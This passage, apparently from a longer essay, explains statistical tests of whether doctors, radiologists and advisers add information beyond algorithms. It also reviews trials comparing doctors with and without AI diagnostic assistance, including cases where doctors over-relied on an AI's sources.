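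If the expert relied only on the record, she couldn't tell the two patients in a pair apart, so a swap should reduce her mistakes as often as it increases them. With yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the number of mistakes only if the patients had different outcomes and she decided differently about them. In those pairs she was right about both patients or wrong about both, and the test checks whether she was right more often than chance would predict.

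Pairs that aren't quite identical weaken the test, because the expert may have reacted to a recorded difference. Suppose there are L pairs and K shuffled versions, and ε is the furthest that any pair's true odds of a swap depart from an even chance. Alur and colleagues prove that a test at significance level α then gives a false positive with probability at most

α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1).

ε is zero when the pairs are identical. With 1,000 pairs, an ε of 0.0001 adds almost ten percentage points to this limit. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the researcher has to accept poorer matches.

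The test doesn't ask who is more accurate. Take 100 patients with identical records, 80 of whom would do well at home:

| | Would do well at home | Would do badly at home |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor allows discharge | 56 | 6 |
| Doctor stops discharge | 24 | 14 |

An algorithm that uses only the record has to treat all these patients alike, so it discharges everyone and is right 80 times, while the doctor is right only 70 times. But 90% of the patients she allows to leave do well, compared with 63% of those she stops, so her decisions add information that the algorithm lacks. In pairs of patients with different outcomes, she would be right about both 49 times for every 9 times she was wrong about both.

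With payoffs of +1 and −1, D is 0.7 − 0.8, or −0.1. Even consulting her is worth nothing, because most of the patients she stops would do well at home. If a bad discharge loses 3 instead of 1, discharging everyone is worth 0.2 per patient and ceding control is worth 0.38, so D is 0.18. Her verdicts and the test result are the same in both cases. Among patients who look alike, a positive result is necessary for D to be positive, but the first case shows that it isn't sufficient.

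### Bleeding patients in three hospitals

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as incorrect if the patient died or had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

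The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which doctors have used since 2000. It adds up points for nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. Scores run from 0 to 23, and according to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely be sent home.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
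|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than all of these simple rules, but they still passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, 44 differed in both outcome and decision. The doctors were right about both patients in 42 of these pairs and wrong about both in 2. The reported p-value is below 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can give. If each pair had been a coin toss, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries.

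This is very strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score didn't include. It is much weaker evidence of how much that knowledge helped, since only about one pair of patients in 23 differed in both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. It also doesn't show that the doctors knew anything a computer couldn't. For example, Alur and colleagues mention that the score ignores blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous, but a hospital could record them by adding a box to its admission form.

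The test also assumes that the doctors' decisions didn't affect the outcomes, but they could have. Urgent treatment happens in hospital, so an admitted patient has more chances to receive it. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small because a different specialist usually decides on treatment and because readmissions reveal many mistaken discharges.

### Groups that an algorithm can't separate

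Exact matches soon run out, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for larger groups of cases that are effectively the same to an algorithm. They choose a family of models and divide the cases so that, within each group, every model's predictions are almost uncorrelated with the outcome. If the expert's predictions still correlate with the outcome inside a group, she is adding information that no model in the family can supply.

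They also prove that, within a group, a simple formula based on her prediction has a lower average squared error than any model in the family. The difference is at least four times the square of the covariance between her prediction and the outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Among the 100 patients above, using the doctor's verdict lowers the squared error of the predicted chance of doing well from 0.160 to 0.143, even though the best decision stays the same with equal stakes.

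The method found such a group among 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models from a public competition had checked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did no better than the models. But on 148 of the images, or 29.6%, all eight models reported a collapse, so they couldn't separate true cases from false alarms. All three radiologists could, to some extent. The published rates imply these counts:

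| | True cases reported, of 106 | False alarms avoided, of 42 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 106 | 0 | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 72.3% |

Each radiologist scored higher than every model in this group on the paper's correlation measure. But if a missed collapse and a false alarm are equally bad, ceding control to radiologist 1 or 3 would have gained only one correct answer in 148, and ceding it to radiologist 2 would have lost nine. If missing a collapse is worse, ceding control to any of the three would have done harm.

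The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private cue. They read the same images differently from the models, and a better model could learn to do that too. The answers counted as correct were the majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of what the three added may have been habits they shared with their colleagues. The 29.6% figure applies to those eight models and isn't an estimate of how often radiologists would help a current system.

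The same limit applies to a contest in which people looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each team had escaped from a puzzle room. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, was right 72.2% of the time, while the best group of people was right 67.3% of the time. Yet within every set of photographs that the algorithm couldn't separate further, people's guesses still helped predict which teams had escaped. People saw the whole photograph, and a model given the whole photograph might learn what they had noticed.

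*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the same bleeding patients. Nine facts about each patient had split the 2,893 patients into 669 sets with identical records, most containing only a handful of people. The new method reduced these to seven groups in which no small decision tree could predict who would have a bad outcome. In some of these groups, the doctors' decisions still helped predict it.

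When the researchers added the doctors' decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients, the average squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement. They then considered policies that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide. One policy left only one group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions.

| | Bad outcomes admitted | Other patients admitted |
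|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide about everyone | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide about one group | 97.4% | 53.6% |

If 42% of patients have bad outcomes, the second policy would miss about 10 more of them per 1,000 patients and avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions. Ceding control over everyone is better only if missing a patient is more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Many doctors would say it is, and the guidelines call for algorithms to catch at least 99% of bad outcomes. But the difference in missed patients comes from only about seven people in the test sample, so the figure of 14 is rough.

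In the highest-risk group, the doctors admitted every patient, as the algorithm would have. D was therefore zero there, whatever else the doctors had noticed.

### What college advisers knew

An adviser's decisions are meant to change the outcome, so they are harder to test than predictions. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who worked with a system that flagged students at risk. The advisers logged 20 kinds of intervention across 3,507 meetings with 424 students. The researchers matched students in pairs using data the university had recorded at enrolment, then swapped the advisers' interventions within each pair.

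Five kinds of intervention were linked to outcomes in ways the recorded data didn't explain:

| Intervention | Outcome it predicted |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | More often a grade average of at least 3.5 that term |
| Asking the student to book an appointment | Less often such an average |
| Correcting the student's schedule | Less often such an average |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | Less often such an average |
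| Recommending a schedule | More often enrolled the next term |

The three negative links could appear even if the advice helped, because an adviser who notices that a student is in trouble will step in more often, and that student may still get lower grades than others. To allow for this, Schechtman and colleagues tested for links in both directions.

The advisers' notes show some of what they knew. One student had a health condition that made long walks between classrooms difficult. Another was at college mainly because of pressure from their father, so the adviser looked for classes that might inspire them. A third had no permanent home and was staying with friends and family. Advisers could reach different conclusions from similar information. One let a student postpone a mathematics course, while another urged a student who wanted a break from mathematics to take it anyway.

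These notes make it plausible that the advisers used private information, but the statistics alone can't establish it. Schechtman and colleagues prove that such data can't show whether an intervention was well targeted, because the intervention itself might have produced the link. The link might also arise because students who plan to come back next term are more likely to ask for a schedule. After correction for multiple tests, the five p-values were all about 0.04 or 0.05, so the evidence is far weaker than for the emergency doctors.

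The researchers estimate that two thirds of all interventions were potentially well targeted. That figure covers all five kinds of intervention, including schedule recommendations, which most students received by default.

The recorded data were also limited mainly to facts from before the students' first class, such as school grades and test scores. In the notes on why advisers asked students to book an appointment, 109 of the 166 reasons concerned low engagement. This usually meant that the student had missed an appointment or never made one, which an algorithm could have learned from the university's own calendar.

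The other 15 kinds of intervention gave no significant result, but this doesn't show that the advisers had no useful information about them. Rare interventions produce few pairs that count. Suppose a doctor stops one discharge in 100, and each time this saves the patient. In a sample of 200 patients she stops two discharges, so at most two pairs can count in her favour. Chance alone would favour her in both pairs a quarter of the time, so the test couldn't detect her knowledge.

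### Doctors and current models

Recent trials mostly measure how much an AI system helps a doctor. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose five cases using either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases. Among the 76 who finished, those with RaDaR were 21.44 percentage points more accurate.

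In the terms of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, this result concerns the marginal value of the AI's information to someone who already has the doctor's. It doesn't show whether the doctors added anything to RaDaR. Deference depends on the value of the doctor's information to a machine that already has its own. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that to estimate this, researchers need to know what the doctor and the AI would each have decided independently.

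In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so following it on every question would have produced 36 more correct answers out of 736 than letting the doctors decide.

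The doctors did know some things the AI got wrong. In 48 cases their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have been right 94.0% of the time. But in 171 cases it was the other way round. The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer, which gave them some indication of when to trust it:

| | Only the AI was right | Only the doctor was right |
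|---|---|---|
| Doctor thought a source supported the AI | 121 | 23 |
| Doctor thought no source supported it | 50 | 25 |

The AI was more likely to be right in both rows. Its share of these cases fell from 84% to 67% when the doctor doubted the sources, so the doubts were informative, but not enough to justify preferring the doctor's answer. Some doubts may have been more informative than others, and an AI that could identify those might do better by following the doctor in those cases.

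The sources could also mislead doctors. In 23 cases, a doctor who had the right answer thought a source supported the AI's wrong one, and in 15 of those cases the doctor gave up the right answer. A doctor's verdict after seeing the AI's answer may therefore carry less independent information than her verdict beforehand. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) assumes that neither side has seen the other's answer, and acknowledges that this isn't true of many real deployments.

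The assistant in this trial ran on Llama-4 Scout, far from the strongest model available. On a larger set of similar questions, the same assistant running on GPT-5 was right 93.0% of the time. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct, although the ones that remain may be those she is best able to catch.

An earlier trial had found an even larger gap. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for those with it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test this.

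The medical reference service epocrates cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and made results worse when the model was better. Radiology was an exception, since AI alone had not reliably beaten doctors there.

How the AI presents its advice also matters, even in radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors' accuracy rose by a significant 12.2 percentage points when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A plain answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. The explanations presumably helped doctors see when the model was wrong, so a doctor and a model can do poorly together because what each knows was combined badly.

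Some doctors now conclude that human oversight could make medical care worse. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 perspective essay in *JAMA* argues that within a few years AI working alone might provide better care than doctors, whether or not they use AI. The trials support this for answering written questions. But in a written case, the doctor and the AI read the same text, and there is no patient whose grey face the doctor could notice. These trials therefore mostly compare how well each uses shared facts, and they can't measure the value of cues that only the doctor would see.

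### When the record grows

Tests on real patients come closer to showing whether experts add information, but the patient's file is partly a doctor's work. Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing actual emergency patients. According to M3 Global Research, the data came from the charts of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. The model had whatever the staff had noticed and written down, so it still needed someone to examine the patient, though it may not have needed a doctor's diagnosis.

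Chen and colleagues show how much depends on what reaches the model. They gave RaDaR the records of the same patients in two forms, once as full clinical notes and once as a standardised list of symptoms and signs. These are its rates of including the right diagnosis among its five suggestions:

| Hospital | Full notes | List only |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% |
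| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% |

An audit that controls only for the list could count information already in a doctor's notes as her private information. She might add much less once the audit controls for the full notes. Both results would be correct, because each measures what she adds to a different set of recorded facts.

Doctors' actions also add information to the notes. Chen and colleagues followed 113 patients with rare diseases through repeated visits and gave RaDaR the notes available at each one. In 61% of cases, it listed the right diagnosis before a doctor had recorded any suspicion of it, though it could list up to ten diseases each time. Each new scan or procedure in the notes was associated with 15% higher odds that the model would go from missing the diagnosis to finding it. Someone had to decide to order those tests, but an audit of the doctors' diagnoses would miss that contribution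 because it would count the recorded results as information the algorithm already has.
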